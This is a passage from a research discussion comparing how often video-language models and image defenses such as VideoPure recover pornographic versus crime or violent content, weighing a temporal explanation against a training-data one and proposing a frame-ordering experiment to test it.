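Models recover pornography more often than crime or violence. The ten image defenses average about 7% on pornography and 3% on the other two categories. VideoPure averages 7.3% on pornography, 1.6% on crime and 1.4% on violence. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to how much each category depends on events over time. A single frame is usually enough to recognize nudity, but a frame of two people grappling could show an assault or a game, and a frame of someone carrying a bag doesn't show whether they stole it.

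Frames that are many seconds apart may not show how such an event begins and ends. Suppression doesn't fully solve this problem. The harmful clip repeats throughout the video and appears in every sampled frame, but widely spaced frames may show its moments out of order.

Zhu and colleagues cite the compression test as support for this explanation. Removing pooling restores detail within each frame but adds no frames, so it should help most with pornography. On average it does, with gains of 11.2 points for pornography, 5.7 for crime and 1.8 for violence. But much of the difference comes from VideoLLaMA3. Without that model, the gains are 7.0, 5.9 and 3.3 points, and LLaVA-Video-32B gained more on crime than on pornography.

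Some crimes are also recognizable from a single frame, such as when a masked person points a gun at a cashier. Cao and colleagues suggest that the training data may simply have contained more pornography than crime. Video classifiers lost little accuracy on clean clips when a defense shuffled the frames, which is another reason for caution.

Researchers could test the role of time by giving a model only the harmful clip, first as one frame, then as several closely spaced frames, and finally as the same frames shuffled. If the model detected violence better with more frames and worse after shuffling, it would be relying on the order of the frames. If one frame worked as well as several, the low scores for violence would need another explanation.
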